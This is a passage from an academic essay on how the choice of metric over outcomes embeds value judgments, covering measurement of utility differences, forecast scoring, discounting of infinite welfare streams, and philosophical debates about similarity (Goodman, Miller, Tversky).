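Most metrics do not come from a single utility. A metric that does must place all outcomes on one line, so among any three outcomes the largest distance is the sum of the other two. The pixel distance on the four ward outcomes meets this condition for every three of them, but the four still don't fit on one line. If we put "alive, lamp on" at 0 and "dead, lamp off" at 0.91, the other two outcomes have to go at 0.01 and 0.9. They are then 0.89 apart on the line, although their pixel distance is 0.91. *Difference measurement spaces* (1981) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a distance to come from positions on a line. It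 gives separate conditions for directed differences, and describes distances as measuring proximity and directed differences as measuring dominance.

### Sizes without an order

Economists have long worked with rankings of outcomes that leave out the sizes of the gaps between them. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) describes ordinalism, the view that preferences only rank options and that utilities only represent the ranking. On this view, any increasing transformation of a utility is as good as the original. For example, wealth and its logarithm rank all fortunes alike, but wealth induces the money distance and its logarithm induces the log distance. Someone who has only a utility-induced distance has the opposite kind of information, because they know the sizes of the gaps but not which way the order runs.

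If ordinalism is right, the question of which metric matches an agent's utility has no answer, because preferences do not determine the sizes of the gaps between utilities. A defender of utility distances must therefore get the sizes from another source, such as choices between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet certain conditions, they follow the expected value of some utility, and any two utilities that represent them in this way differ only in their unit and origin. That determines the utility-induced distance up to its unit, which is enough for bounds on expected utility. Baccelli and Mongin call such a utility "relatively cardinal", because the result assumes that expected value is the form of the representation. The theorem does not settle whether the gaps also measure how *strongly* the agent prefers one outcome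 to another, which economists argued about for years after the war.

Another source is asking people to compare the gaps themselves. Baccelli and Mongin find the idea in a passage by Vilfredo Pareto, who dismissed such comparisons as too imprecise for science. Oskar Lange took it up in 1934, and Franz Alt soon afterwards gave a sound proof that the comparisons can yield a utility. *On the notion of measurable utility* (2023) adds that Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet were probably unaware of Alt's theorem when they published their own in 1955, because Alt had written in German.

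Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, start from judgments about which of two things a person prefers and which of two pairs has the larger gap in preference. One of their axioms makes the order within a pair irrelevant, so gaps, like distances, have no sign. To build the utility, they choose one alternative as the origin and one gap as the unit, then measure every other alternative's distance from the origin. The person's preferences determine whether that number is positive or negative. The resulting utility is unique apart from its unit and origin.

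Without the preference judgments, the sign of the utility would be undetermined. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky treat this case as an absolute-difference structure in the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). The only data are comparisons of unsigned gaps, so multiplying a utility that fits them by a negative number gives another that fits equally well. Their theorem on algebraic differences uses signed gaps, so going from $a$ to $b$ differs from going from $b$ to $a$. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) applies that theorem to compare changes and gets a function that is unique up to its origin and a *positive* unit. Pivato's *Multiutility representations for incomplete difference preorders* (2012) also ranks changes from one state to another, but lets some pairs of changes be incomparable. A family of utilities then represents the ranking, much as a set of utilities induces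 a distance, but each change keeps its direction.

These theorems start with comparisons of distances instead of numbers, so they need more outcomes than the three-point proof. Utilities of 0, 1 and 3 for three outcomes put the gaps in the same order of size as utilities of 0, 1 and 4, so comparing gaps cannot distinguish them. Suppes and Winet therefore require a midpoint in value between any two alternatives. With enough outcomes, the judgments don't need to include which of two unequal gaps is larger. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) proves that if two continuous utilities on a connected space agree on the order of outcomes and on which gaps are equal, they can differ only in unit and origin.

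Suppes and Winet also suggest an experiment. A housewife who owns none of six household appliances receives a toaster and a waxer. She must then trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Presumably she picks the exchange that gains her more, so a series of such choices compares all the gaps in value between appliances. This assumes that owning one appliance doesn't change the value of another, and Suppes and Winet concede that six items are too few to satisfy their axioms. Because she gives up one appliance to get another, her choices contain the sign of each gap as well as its size. If she had only said how different a toaster is from a waffle iron, we would not know which one she prefers.

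### Ranking errors

A metric can rank mistakes about outcomes without specifying which outcomes are good. Suppose the true outcome is $x$, and we score each forecast by its Wasserstein distance from the truth. All of the forecast's probability must be moved to $x$, so the score is the average of $d(x,y)$ over outcomes $y$, weighted by the probability the forecast gives them. The scorer acts like someone who maximises expected utility, where the "utility" of predicting $y$ is $-d(x,y)$.

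If two metrics rank all forecasts alike when the truth is $x$, the uniqueness part of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies that their distances from $x$ can differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. The constant is zero because the distance from $x$ to itself is zero in both metrics. The factor is the same for every $x$ because the distance from $x$ to $y$ equals the distance from $y$ to $x$. So two metrics that rank all forecasts alike, whatever the truth is, differ only in their unit.

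The ranking therefore depends on all the ratios between distances, not just on which outcome is closer. Under the distance in degrees, a forecast with a 1/4 chance of being 4 degrees off is as bad as one that is certainly 1 degree off. If we use the square root of that distance instead, the chance has to be 1/2 for the two forecasts to be equally bad. Both metrics put temperatures in the same order of closeness to the truth, but they give different tradeoffs between the size of an error and its probability.

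Because a metric is symmetric, it also treats opposite errors as equally bad. Forecasting that pipes will burst when they survive scores the same as forecasting that they will survive when they burst. Most homeowners would much prefer the first error, which wastes a night's heating, to the second, which leaves them with a flooded house. To score the errors differently, they would need a directed distance, which need not be symmetric.

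Even an agent's own utility-induced distance does not rank forecasts by their error in expected utility. Suppose the room is really at 21 degrees, which has a utility of −3 for the person who wants 20. A forecast with even odds of 20 and 22 degrees has an expected utility of −3, which is correct. A certain forecast of 20.5 degrees has an expected utility of −1.5, which is off by 1.5. But the Wasserstein distance is 3 for the even-odds forecast and 1.5 for the certain one, because errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Someone who scores by this distance cares about being wrong in each possible case, while someone who only compares actions by expected utility should choose the even-odds forecast.

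### Why the stakes need a constant

A metric on a finite set of outcomes doesn't rule out any utility function, because every utility function on the set has a Lipschitz constant under every metric. The agent may care a great deal about the difference between two outcomes that are very close under the metric. The utilities of $x$ and $y$ are guaranteed to differ by at most $L\,d(x,y)$ only if the modeller also assumes that the Lipschitz constant is at most $L$.

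Only this product matters, since changing $L$ can offset a change of units. In the heated room, a constant of 3 per degree allows a person who wants 20 degrees and loses 3 units of utility for each degree away from it. It also allows a person who hates 20 degrees and gains 3 units for each degree away from it. It excludes anyone who loses 5 units per degree.

Modellers often state a tolerance instead of a constant, by deciding that any forecast within some Wasserstein distance $\delta$ of the truth is good enough. If they also want expected utility never to be off by more than $\epsilon$, they have limited the utilities they can serve. Take two outcomes $x$ and $y$ whose distance $D$ is at least $\delta$, and suppose that $x$ is certain to happen. A forecast that moves a share $\delta/D$ of the probability to $y$ is at distance $\delta$ from the truth, so the modeller accepts it. Its error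 in expected utility is $\delta/D$ times the difference in utility between $x$ and $y$. For this to be at most $\epsilon$, we need

$$|U(x)-U(y)|\le\frac{\epsilon}{\delta}\,D.$$

Suppose a heating engineer accepts any forecast within half a degree and wants expected utility to be right to within 1. The engineer therefore assumes that utility changes by no more than 2 per degree between temperatures at least half a degree apart. The person whose utility has a slope of 3 exceeds this limit. If the room is at 20 degrees, a forecast of 20.5 with certainty misjudges their utility by 1.5. Between closer temperatures, the engineer's tolerance is less strict than a Lipschitz constant. It allows a utility that is flat except for a drop of 1 at freezing, because no forecast can misjudge that utility by more than 1.

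## Can a choice of metric settle how much the far future counts?

Economists who compare infinite streams of welfare have proved that the choice of metric can have ethical consequences. In their models, an outcome is a whole history $x=(x_1,x_2,x_3,\dots)$, where $x_t$ is the welfare of year $t$. Suppose for now that each year is either good, with welfare 1, or ruined, with welfare 0.

A ranking of streams is *continuous* under a metric if, whenever $x$ is better than $y$, every stream close enough to $x$ is better than every stream close enough to $y$. Lauwers (2014) recounts in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* that the economist Tjalling Koopmans, whose work began this literature in 1960, argued that a small change in a prospect should not drastically change its place in the ranking. Which changes count as small, however, depends on the metric.

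### Ruin that comes late

The *halving metric* adds up the yearly differences and gives each year half the weight of the year before:

$$d(x,y)=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\,|x_t-y_t|.$$

The *largest-gap metric* is the largest difference in any single year (or, if there is no largest, the smallest number that no difference exceeds).

Let $s_n$ be the stream with $n$ good years followed by ruin forever. It differs from the all-good stream in every year after $n$, so the halving distance between them is $2^{-(n+1)}+2^{-(n+2)}+\dots=2^{-n}$. For $n=50$, that is less than $10^{-15}$. The largest-gap distance is 1 for every $n$.

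Let $z$ be the stream in which only the first year is ruined. If a ranking is continuous under the halving metric and the all-good stream ranks above $z$, then so does every stream close enough to the all-good one, including $s_n$ once $n$ is large. So a world that ends after year $n$ ranks above a world that has one bad year and then thrives forever. Continuity implies that such an $n$ exists but doesn't determine how large it must be.

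The largest-gap metric has no such consequence, because $s_n$ never gets closer to the all-good stream. Any two different streams of zeros and ones are exactly 1 apart, so no stream has close neighbours and every ranking is continuous. But this metric is odd too, since a stream with one ruined year is as far from the all-good stream as a stream of eternal ruin is.

A modeller could choose the halving metric without thinking about future generations. To add up yearly differences over an infinite future, we need weights with a finite total, so the weights must approach zero.

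### Three ways to value the future

Consider three utilities, each of which gives the all-good stream a value of 1 and the all-ruined stream a value of 0. The first counts each year half as much as the year before, so it is $\sum 0.5^t x_t$. The second counts each year nine-tenths as much as the year before, so it is $\frac19\sum 0.9^t x_t$. The third is the long-run average, the limit of average welfare over the first $T$ years as $T$ grows. (If the averages never settle down, we can take the lowest level they keep coming back to.)

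| Utility | Value of $n$ good years, then ruin | Halving metric | Largest-gap metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting by 0.5 a year | $1-0.5^n$ | Lipschitz, constant 1 | Lipschitz, constant 1 |
| Discounting by 0.9 a year | $1-0.9^n$ | Continuous, not Lipschitz | Lipschitz, constant 1 |
| Long-run average | 0 | Not continuous | Lipschitz, constant 1 |

All three utilities are averages of some kind, so if two outcomes differ by at most a given amount in every year, their utilities also differ by at most that amount, which explains the last column. Under the halving metric, the first utility has Lipschitz constant 1 because it uses the same weights as the metric.

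The second utility is continuous under the halving metric. The years after $T$ together contribute at most $0.9^T$, so two streams that match for long enough have nearly the same value. But ruin after year $n$ lowers the utility by $0.9^n$ while moving the stream a distance of only $0.5^n$, and the ratio of the two, $1.8^n$, grows without limit. It is about 357 for $n=10$ and 5.8 trillion for $n=50$. The long-run average is not even continuous, because it is 0 for every $s_n$ but 1 for the all-good stream, to which the $s_n$ converge.

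The cutoff depends on how fast the metric's weights fade. If the metric weights year $t$ in proportion to $\gamma^t$, then a utility that discounts by $\beta$ a year is Lipschitz exactly when $\beta\le\gamma$. As long as yearly welfare stays in a fixed range, all these metrics have the same convergent sequences of streams and therefore the same continuous rankings. So continuity requires only that the effect of ruin becomes negligible if it comes late enough, but a Lipschitz constant also sets a minimum rate at which that effect must shrink. With a constant of $L$ under the halving metric, ruin after year $n$ can lower utility by at most $L/2^n$.

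The choice of metric affects how we judge forecasts. Suppose the all-good stream is certain to happen, but a forecast gives a 10% chance of ruin after year 50. The forecast's Wasserstein distance from the truth is about $9\times10^{-17}$ under the halving metric and 0.1 under the largest-gap metric. The error in expected utility is also about $9\times10^{-17}$ for an agent with a discount factor of 0.5, but 0.0005 for one with a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.1 for one who cares about the long-run average.

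The bound on expected utility can be useless in practice even with a finite planning horizon, which a modeller might consider more realistic. If history stops after 1,000 years, the plain average of yearly welfare has a Lipschitz constant under the halving metric, but that constant is $2^{1000}/1000$, or about $10^{298}$. With a constant that large, the bound is useful only if the forecast is practically perfect.

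### Treating every year alike

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that when people live cannot affect the value of their happiness. Economists turn this into an axiom called *finite anonymity*, which requires that swapping the welfare of any two years in a stream leaves the stream equally good. Under the halving metric, the only continuous ranking that satisfies this axiom rates all streams equally good.

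To see why, suppose that $x$ is better than $y$. Let $x'$ be the first $n$ years of $x$, then the first $n$ years of $y$, then good years for ever. Let $y'$ be the first $n$ years of $y$, then the first $n$ years of $x$, then good years for ever. Since $x'$ matches $x$ for $n$ years, $x'$ and $x$ are at most $2^{-n}$ apart, and so are $y'$ and $y$. By continuity, $x'$ is better than $y'$ if $n$ is large enough. But we can turn one into the other by swapping $n$ pairs of years, so by finite anonymity they are equally good, which is a contradiction.

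In *Myopic Economic Agents* (1981), Donald Brown and L. M. Lewis answered a version of the question of how far we would have to move from the halving metric before a continuous ranking could give weight to the remote future. Raut (1986) extends their results to cover uncertainty as well as time in *Myopic Topologies on General Commodity Spaces*. Brown and Lewis allow yearly welfare to be any number, as long as each stream is bounded. A ranking is *strongly myopic* if, whenever $x$ is better than $y$, adding any fixed bounded stream of benefits to $y$ does not reverse the preference as long as the benefits start late enough.

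Brown and Lewis work with topologies, which specify closeness without a single numerical distance. A topology is strongly myopic if every complete ranking that is continuous under it is strongly myopic. Within a standard technical class (locally convex Hausdorff topologies), they prove that the *Mackey topology* is the finest strongly myopic one, meaning that every other strongly myopic topology in the class makes fewer distinctions. One way to measure the distance between two streams is to multiply each year's difference by a weight and take the largest result, with weights that fade to zero over time. Streams get arbitrarily close in the Mackey topology if they do so under every distance of this kind. An economist who wants to allow for concern about the remote future therefore needs a topology that makes some distinction the Mackey topology doesn't, as the largest-gap metric does.

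Shinotsuka (1997) shows in *Equity, continuity, and myopia* that under the Mackey topology, too, equal treatment and continuity leave only the trivial ranking.

The *product topology*, in which streams converge if they do so year by year, is more extreme. It is the topology of the halving metric if yearly welfare stays in a fixed range. Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo (2026) prove in *Future-blindness and the product topology* that it is the finest locally convex topology under which continuous rankings are "eventually blind", meaning that benefits delayed long enough cannot reverse a preference, however fast they grow with the delay. Suppose a benefit of $2^n$ a year starts after year $n$ and lasts for ever. An agent who discounts by half each year values it at 1, however large $n$ is. But as $n$ grows, these streams converge in the product topology to no benefit at all. So if yearly welfare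 has no upper limit, even an agent who halves the weight of each successive year cares too much about the future for its ranking to be continuous.

### When late years do not fade

Since the largest-gap metric does not shrink late differences, it might seem to be compatible with equal treatment. Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, proved otherwise, with a theorem that Diamond credits to Yaari. Let yearly welfare take any value from 0 to 1. Then no complete and transitive ranking satisfies all three of these conditions:

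- continuity under the largest-gap metric,
- finite anonymity, and
- *strong Pareto*, by which a stream is better than another if at least one year is better and none is worse.

Any discounted sum of yearly welfare satisfies the first condition and strong Pareto but not anonymity. The long-run average satisfies the first condition and anonymity but not strong Pareto, because a ruined century does not change the average. Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel later showed that the conflict remains even if the Pareto condition applies only when every year is better.

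Diamond's theorem needs intermediate levels of welfare, because if welfare can only be zero or one, every ranking is continuous under the largest-gap metric. This suggests that weakening continuity might avoid the theorem's conclusion. Svensson (1980) proved in *Equity Among Generations* that some complete rankings satisfy both equal treatment and strong Pareto. Svensson's ranking is continuous under a metric that adds up the yearly differences without weights and caps the total at 1. Under that metric, losing a millionth of a unit every year forever is as far from the all-good stream as eternal ruin, so continuity requires very little.

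Kuntal Banerjee and Tapan Mitra later showed that this metric is the coarsest that allows such a ranking within a class of metrics with natural properties, as Estevan, Maura and Valero (2024) report in *Intergenerational Preferences and Continuity*.

Kaushik Basu and Mitra (2003) dropped continuity but asked for a utility instead of just a ranking. They proved that no utility satisfies both finite anonymity and strong Pareto, even if welfare is always 0 or 1. Their proof starts by listing all the fractions between 0 and 1 as $q_1,q_2,\dots$. For each real number $r$ between 0 and 1, let $x(r)$ be the stream in which year $t$ is good exactly when $q_t<r$, and let $x^+(r)$ be the same stream with one bad year made good. By strong Pareto, $x^+(r)$ has a higher utility than $x(r)$, so there is a gap between the two utilities.

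If $s$ is larger than $r$, then $x(s)$ has infinitely many good years that $x(r)$ lacks. By anonymity, we can move the extra good year of $x^+(r)$ to one of these years without changing its utility. Then $x(s)$ is at least as good in every year and better in some, so its utility is higher than that of $x^+(r)$. The gaps for different values of $r$ therefore don't overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, but there are uncountably many values of $r$ and only countably many fractions, so no such utility exists.

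An agent who treats all years alike and welcomes every improvement has no utility function over infinite streams. Diamond's theorem follows, because a ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and is continuous under the largest-gap metric always has a utility function. We also can't use a Lipschitz constant to bound this agent's lost value, whichever metric we choose, because there is no utility function for the constant to apply to.

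These results don't rule out Svensson's complete ranking, but nobody can use it. Lauwers and William Zame independently showed that no one can explicitly describe a complete ranking that combines equal treatment with sensitivity to improvements. Lauwers concludes that Svensson's existence proof adds almost nothing to the discussion of how to order streams.

Incomplete rankings are more practical. One compares two streams of welfare by their totals up to some year, provided that from then on one stream is never worse than the other. It gives a bad year now the same weight as a bad year a thousand years from now, but it cannot compare a stream that alternates between good and ruined years with one that alternates in the opposite order.

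An incomplete ranking can give weight to late years and still be compatible with the halving metric. In *Ordering infinite utility streams*, Alcantud and Dubey (2016) rank $x$ at least as high as $y$ only if $\sum_{t\le k}t\,x_t$ is at least as large for $x$ as for $y$ at every horizon $k$. This ranking satisfies strong Pareto and never strictly favours moving a better year earlier. It is continuous under the halving metric in the weaker sense that "at least as good as" carries over to limits. The streams $s_n$ and $z$ from the earlier example are incomparable under it, because $s_n$ is ahead at short horizons and $z$ at long ones.

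### Is continuity the value judgment?

A defender of neutral metrics can reply that the value judgment in all these results is the assumption of continuity, and that the metric is only a way of stating it. A metric alone does not rank any streams. Svensson wrote that a continuity assumption "also reflects a value judgement", in a passage that Andrade and colleagues quote. Estevan and colleagues start with a ranking, rather than a topology, and find the topologies that make it continuous. They also show how to build a directed distance from any ranking, so the metric can come from the values.

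The reply is correct about a metric that nobody uses to restrict rankings. But continuity has no content until someone supplies a metric or a topology. Lauwers (1997), in *Continuity and equity with infinite horizons*, says that infinite streams have "no natural topology" and calls the content of continuity manipulable. Two economists could both accept Koopmans's argument about small changes and disagree only about the metric. If one uses the halving metric and the other the largest-gap metric, only the first must treat late enough ruin as negligible. I therefore think the value judgment comes from the continuity requirement and the metric together, and in this case the metric makes the difference.

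Economists also choose topologies for reasons unrelated to ethics. Suppose a society can wait $n$ years in ruin and then enjoy welfare of $n/(n+1)$ every year for ever. If plans are ranked by their long-run average welfare, waiting one more year is always better, but waiting for ever yields nothing, so no plan is best. Under the product topology, long waits are close to waiting for ever, so any continuous ranking has a best plan. For this kind of reason, Andrade and colleagues call continuity in this topology a very convenient assumption.

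Markets provide another reason. Aloisio Araujo proved that for any topology finer than the Mackey topology and coarser than that of the largest-gap metric, some economy with two traders and continuous preferences has no competitive equilibrium. In Raut's version of the proof, one trader cares only about the infinitely remote future, while the other values consumption at every date. The first trader loses nothing by giving up everything before any year $n$, so an efficient trade would leave that trader with nothing at any date. But the trader would then be worse off than without trading. This gives someone modelling markets a good reason to assume impatience, but no reason to think that late ruin matters less.

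Choosing the largest-gap metric doesn't guarantee concern for the future either. Koopmans used it, and said he preferred on ethical grounds to treat generations alike, but four further postulates led to discounting. One requires that the ranking of two streams stay the same if both are postponed by a year and given the same first year. Koopmans called the resulting loss to distant generations "perhaps a pity, but not a sin" in his Nobel lecture.

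The postulates leave the discount rate open, and even a very low rate can lead to ruin. In an example from Lauwers, a society can live off a forest at a welfare of 0.25 forever, or $n$ generations can live at 0.1 so that the next $n$ can live at 1, which uses up the forest and leaves zero for everyone after them. With a discount factor of 0.99 per generation, the best choice is $n=79$, which gives a discounted average welfare of about 0.30 and ends in ruin after 158 generations. With a factor of 0.999, the planner still destroys the forest, but after 1,596 generations.

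## Is similarity between whole states of the world ever a plain fact?

The halving and largest-gap metrics disagree about whether ruin after fifty good years is close to no ruin. If any two histories had a definite degree of similarity, as any two suitcases have a definite difference in weight, at most one of these metrics could be right, and a modeller could look for the right one without consulting anybody's values. In his 1972 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, 2020), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that similarity is not definite in this way.

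### Counting what two outcomes share

Goodman showed that if every class of things counts as a property, every pair of things has the same number of properties in common, so the obvious measure of similarity, counting shared properties, rates all pairs as equally similar. The hospital ward has four possible outcomes, and there are 15 ways to pick one or more of them, so there are 15 properties. Any two outcomes share 4 of these, because a class that contains both may include or omit each of the other two. Each of the two also has 4 properties that the other lacks, and the remaining 3 belong to neither.

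"Alive, lamp on" and "alive, lamp off" share four properties. In both, the patient is alive. Both are also "alive or lit" and "alive or dark", and both have the trivial property of being one of the four outcomes. "Alive, lamp on" and "dead, lamp off" also share four properties, though they seem to have nothing in common. In both, the patient is alive exactly when the lamp is on. Both are also "alive or dark" and "dead or lit", and both have the trivial property.

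In general, any two of $n$ things share $2^{n-2}$ of the $2^n-1$ properties. If there are infinitely many things, every pair shares infinitely many properties, so counting doesn't help either. Satosi Watanabe derived a similar result in 1969 for properties built from a finite stock with "and", "or" and "not". It is called the "ugly duckling theorem" because, by this count, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

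Suppose a modeller accepts all this and defines the distance between two outcomes as the number of properties that one has and the other lacks. On the ward, any two different outcomes are then 8 apart. Up to scale, this is the discrete metric, under which the Wasserstein distance equals total variation. So a modeller who refuses to favour any property still gets a metric, but under it every wrong outcome is equally far from the truth.

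Goodman considered weighting properties by importance, but objected that importance varies with who is comparing and why. At an airport, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the luggage, while the pilot cares mostly about its weight and the owner about where it is going. In another example, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water coloured bright red with vegetable dye. The first two look most alike because both liquids are colourless, but to a thirsty person the first and third are more alike because both are drinkable.

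### The weather in two vocabularies

Most people would object that "alive exactly when the lamp is on" is a contrived property, and that a sensible count covers only basic features, such as whether the patient is alive and whether the lamp is on. Philosophers of science have tested this idea at length. Karl Popper wanted to explain how science can progress from one false theory to another, which requires some false theories to be closer to the truth than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) recounts that Pavel Tichý proposed measuring this closeness by counting errors about basic features, using the weather as an example.

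Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. The theory that it is cold, rainy and windy has one error, and the theory that it is cold, dry and still has three. David Miller objected that the count depends on the vocabulary. Call the weather "Minnesotan" if it is hot if and only if it is rainy, and "Arizonan" if it is hot if and only if it is windy. The true weather is then hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. In these terms, the first theory has three errors, because weather with rain and wind but no heat is neither Minnesotan nor Arizonan. The second theory is wrong only about heat, because cold, dry and still weather is both Minnesotan and Arizonan.

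| Theory | Errors about hot, rainy, windy | Errors about hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | 1 |

The reversal occurs with any positive weights. This is because each theory makes all the errors of the one above it in the table plus one more in the first vocabulary, and all the errors of the one below it plus one more in the second.

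We can't tell by logic alone which vocabulary is contrived. Someone who grew up with "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan" and "windy" as "hot if and only if Arizonan".

The same trick applies to the ward example. Suppose we describe each outcome by whether the lamp is on and whether the lamp "matches" the patient, meaning that it is on exactly when the patient is alive. If the truth is "alive, lamp on", then "alive, lamp off" is wrong about both features, while "dead, lamp off" is wrong only about whether the lamp is on. Under this description, "dead, lamp off" is therefore closer to the truth than "alive, lamp off".

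Which of two forecasts is closer to the truth can depend on how we describe the world, even when the features are numbers rather than yes-or-no. Suppose one forecast of a house's temperature is 1 degree too high on both floors, and another is 2 degrees too high upstairs and 2 too low downstairs. The first forecast is closer on each floor. But we could also describe the house by two weighted averages, one that gives upstairs 60% of the weight and one that gives it 40%. The first forecast is off by 1 degree on both averages, while the second is off by only 0.4. Neither description leaves anything out, because the two averages determine the two temperatures.

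Miller published a numerical version of the puzzle in 1975. Eyre (2023), in *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox*, proposes to resolve it by accounting for the errors and uncertainties in observations and predictions. If the thermometers on the two floors err independently, for example, the two averages usually err together. A comparison that allows for this correlation favours the first forecast in both descriptions.

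This makes the distance depend on how easily measurement error could produce a discrepancy, which is a matter of fact once we have chosen the instruments. But a light meter can detect whether the lamp is on about as reliably as a heart monitor can detect whether the patient is alive, so measurement error gives no reason to treat the patient's death as a larger difference than switching the lamp on or off.

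### Are some descriptions privileged?

One reply to Miller is that "hot", "rainy" and "windy" correspond to real divisions in nature, while "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" do not. On this view, nature determines the respects in which states can be similar. David Lewis held in 1983 that only some classes correspond to natural properties, and that things resemble each other by sharing those properties. A raven and a writing desk both belong to the class of ravens and writing desks, but this doesn't make them at all alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) similarly defines a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than human interests.

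This reply blocks Goodman's count, but we then need to know which properties are natural. Suppose we learn only that it is rainy. If we count errors about heat, rain and wind, the theory "cold, rainy, windy" is certain to have one error fewer than "cold, dry, windy". This isn't certain if we count errors in Miller's vocabulary. The encyclopedia's article on truthlikeness suggests looking for evidence in causal relations, since real properties may be the ones that take part in them. David Armstrong, another defender of real divisions, left the question to developed science.

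W. V. O. Quine also gave science this role in "Natural Kinds", in a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012). In his account, natural selection gave humans a sense of similarity that helped them predict successfully. Science then gradually replaced that sense with more objective standards, by which things are similar to the degree that they are "interchangeable parts of the cosmic machine".

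Two spark plugs are similar by Quine's standard because either would work in the same engine. But a whole history of the world isn't part of a larger machine, so we can't swap it for another history in the same way. We could instead call two present states similar if they lead to similar futures, but then we would need a measure of similarity between futures. Quine's standard is therefore more helpful for comparing things within a world than for comparing whole outcomes.

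Tichý replied differently, denying that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. Graham Oddie and others have developed the geometry behind this reply. In each vocabulary, the possibilities form the corners of a cube, and neighbouring corners differ in one basic condition. "Hot, rainy, windy" and "cold, rainy, windy" are neighbours in the first cube, but their supposed translations are at opposite corners of the second. If a possibility's identity includes its position relative to the others, at least one of the translations must be wrong. In *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, Raclavský likewise rejects Miller's demand that translation preserve closeness to the truth.

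The drawback is that two research groups could face the same weather and gather corresponding evidence, yet one would end up near the truth and the other far from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a realist who wants to avoid this must accept that some vocabularies are better than others. For a modeller, Tichý's reply also makes the choice of metric part of the choice of how to describe outcomes.

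### From respects to weights

Even if everyone agreed that heat, rain and wind were the right respects in which to compare states of the world, they would still need weights to compare some theories. If the truth is hot, rainy and windy, then "hot, rainy, still" makes one error and "cold, dry, windy" makes two. With equal weights, the first is closer to the truth. But the pilot of a light aircraft might count an error about wind three times as heavily as the others, and then the second is closer, with a total error of 2 rather than 3. The fact that all three properties are natural doesn't determine how much an error about rain should count relative to an error about wind.

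Physics does not determine the weights in the ward example either. The masses, charges and positions of the particles in a patient's body change very little between the minute before death and the minute after. A metric that weighted those quantities equally for every particle would put the two states close together, much as the pixel distance does.

Peter Gärdenfors's *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) starts from human perception and thought. Each domain, such as colour, pitch or location, has its own space, in which nearby points are similar. A natural property is a convex region of such a space, so if two shades are red, every shade between them is red too. People can then explain why blue is closer to purple than to yellow without first listing every property that colours share. *Naturalness and Convex Class Nominalism* examines a related theory that identifies natural properties with convex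 classes in a space of dissimilarities. Because such a theory uses distances to explain which properties are natural, it can't use natural properties to explain those distances.

Goodman doubted that even a single domain has only one correct order. Middle C is closer in frequency to the D next to it than to the C an octave higher, but many listeners would say the two Cs are more alike. He also thought that laboratory maps of sensory qualities create a standard of similarity rather than reflect an existing one. To check such a map against everyday judgments, we would have to know the conditions under which people make those judgments, and he saw no satisfactory way to find out.

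Defenders of conceptual spaces accept that similarity depends on context, and build this into the theory. The context determines which spaces are relevant and how far to stretch each of their axes, and the similarity of two things is then precise. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks similarity is too vague for science. Goodman had conceded part of it by comparing similarity to motion, which is also definite only relative to a frame of reference. But overall similarity is still not a fact about two outcomes alone, because someone has to specify the context before there is a metric to use.

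### What people do when they judge similarity

People compare things easily, without considering every property they could share. For *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) asked 40 people to list the features of 12 vehicles and another 48 to rate how similar the vehicles were. The second group tended to rate two vehicles as more similar when they shared more of the listed features (correlation 0.68). People in the same culture therefore seem to compare things in roughly the same respects, which explains why similarity so often feels like a plain fact.

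In Tversky's *contrast model*, each thing has a set of features, and a function $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is. If $A$ and $B$ are the feature sets of $a$ and $b$, the similarity of $a$ to $b$ is

$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A\setminus B)-\beta f(B\setminus A).$$

The first term rewards common features, and the other two penalise features that only $a$ or only $b$ has. The numbers $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the task. If $\theta$ is zero and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the model reduces to a weighted count of differences. The weights in Beckers and colleagues' metric for causal models stand for importance to the researcher, whereas those in Tversky's model reflect things like intensity, frequency and familiarity, which can make a car alarm prominent even to someone who doesn't care about the car.

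When people judge how similar $a$ is to $b$, Tversky thinks they focus on $a$, so $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. Judged similarity should therefore be higher when the more prominent thing comes second. When Tversky asked 69 students which phrase they preferred, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and only 3 chose the reverse. Two further groups of 77 rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the order of each pair reversed between groups. The average rating was higher when the less prominent country came first.

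The effect does not depend on how people use the word "similar". In an experiment with briefly flashed letters, 32 people had to say whether a letter was the same as a standard. When one letter contained the other, as E contains F, they wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time if the standard was the larger letter and 12.4% if it was the smaller one. Data from Ernst Rothkopf's earlier study of Morse code show the same pattern. In 336 of 555 comparisons between signals of different lengths, listeners confused the two more often when the shorter signal came first. In 181, they confused them more often when the longer signal came first.

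Metrics are symmetric, so no metric can represent these judgments, though a directed distance could. Tversky also grants that symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others. The contrast model predicts symmetric answers when people are asked how similar two things are *to each other*. The asymmetries are therefore a problem for someone who treats every rating as a measurement of distance, but they do not show that a modeller must compare outcomes asymmetrically.

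In Tversky's example against the triangle inequality, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all. Tversky doesn't claim that this refutes the triangle inequality. But the example suggests that people compare different pairs in different respects, while a metric requires one set of respects and weights for all pairs.

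### Nixon and the button

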